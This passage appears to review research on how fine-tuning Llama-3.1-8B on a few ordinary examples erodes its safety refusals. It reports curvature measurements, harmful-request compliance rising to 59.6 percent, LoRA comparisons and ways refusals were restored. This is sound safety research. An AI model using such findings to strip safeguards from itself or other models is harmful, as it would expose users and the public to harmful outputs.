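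Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured curvature at several stages of training in Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained the model further on about 10,000 refusals, which lowered the steepest curvature of the loss on refusals about 100-fold in most layers. When they then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, the curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer. In a similar model trained on science questions, the curvature in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

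The papers disagree less than their descriptions suggest. Springer and colleagues measured how curvature is spread across directions, while Guo and colleagues measured how its absolute size changes. Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature for refusals was concentrated in few directions. Before the extra training, the direction with the most curvature in each part of the network accounted for an average of 49 percent of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions.

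The 100-fold drop may also partly reflect how Guo and colleagues measured curvature. They used the empirical Fisher, whose squared gradients shrink as the model assigns more probability to the correct token. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the estimate by a factor of 100, even if the network is just as sensitive to changes in its weights. For a choice between two tokens, the true Fisher would shrink only about ninefold. Some of the later rise in curvature could likewise be a result of the model losing its refusals rather than the cause. This measurement effect would not explain why curvature rose in the last layer while it fell in the middle ones.

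The model with extra refusal training complied with none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, and with 59.6 percent after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. Its MMLU score also fell, from 63.1 to 47.2 percent, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as much milder than the behavioral change. With LoRA, compliance was only 11.0 percent after 100 examples but rose to 31.2 percent after 5,000.

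Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disconnects it from the output. They copied the last layer's activations from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal. This is weak evidence because the model does very little computation after the last layer, so copying those activations is almost the same as copying the output.

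The ability to refuse, like the knowledge that unlearning methods suppress, seems to have remained mostly in the weights after the model stopped refusing. The stronger evidence is that brief retraining on ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase also lowered compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without changing the weights, but this is weak evidence at best, because a model that recognized nothing harmful might also continue such a phrase with a refusal.
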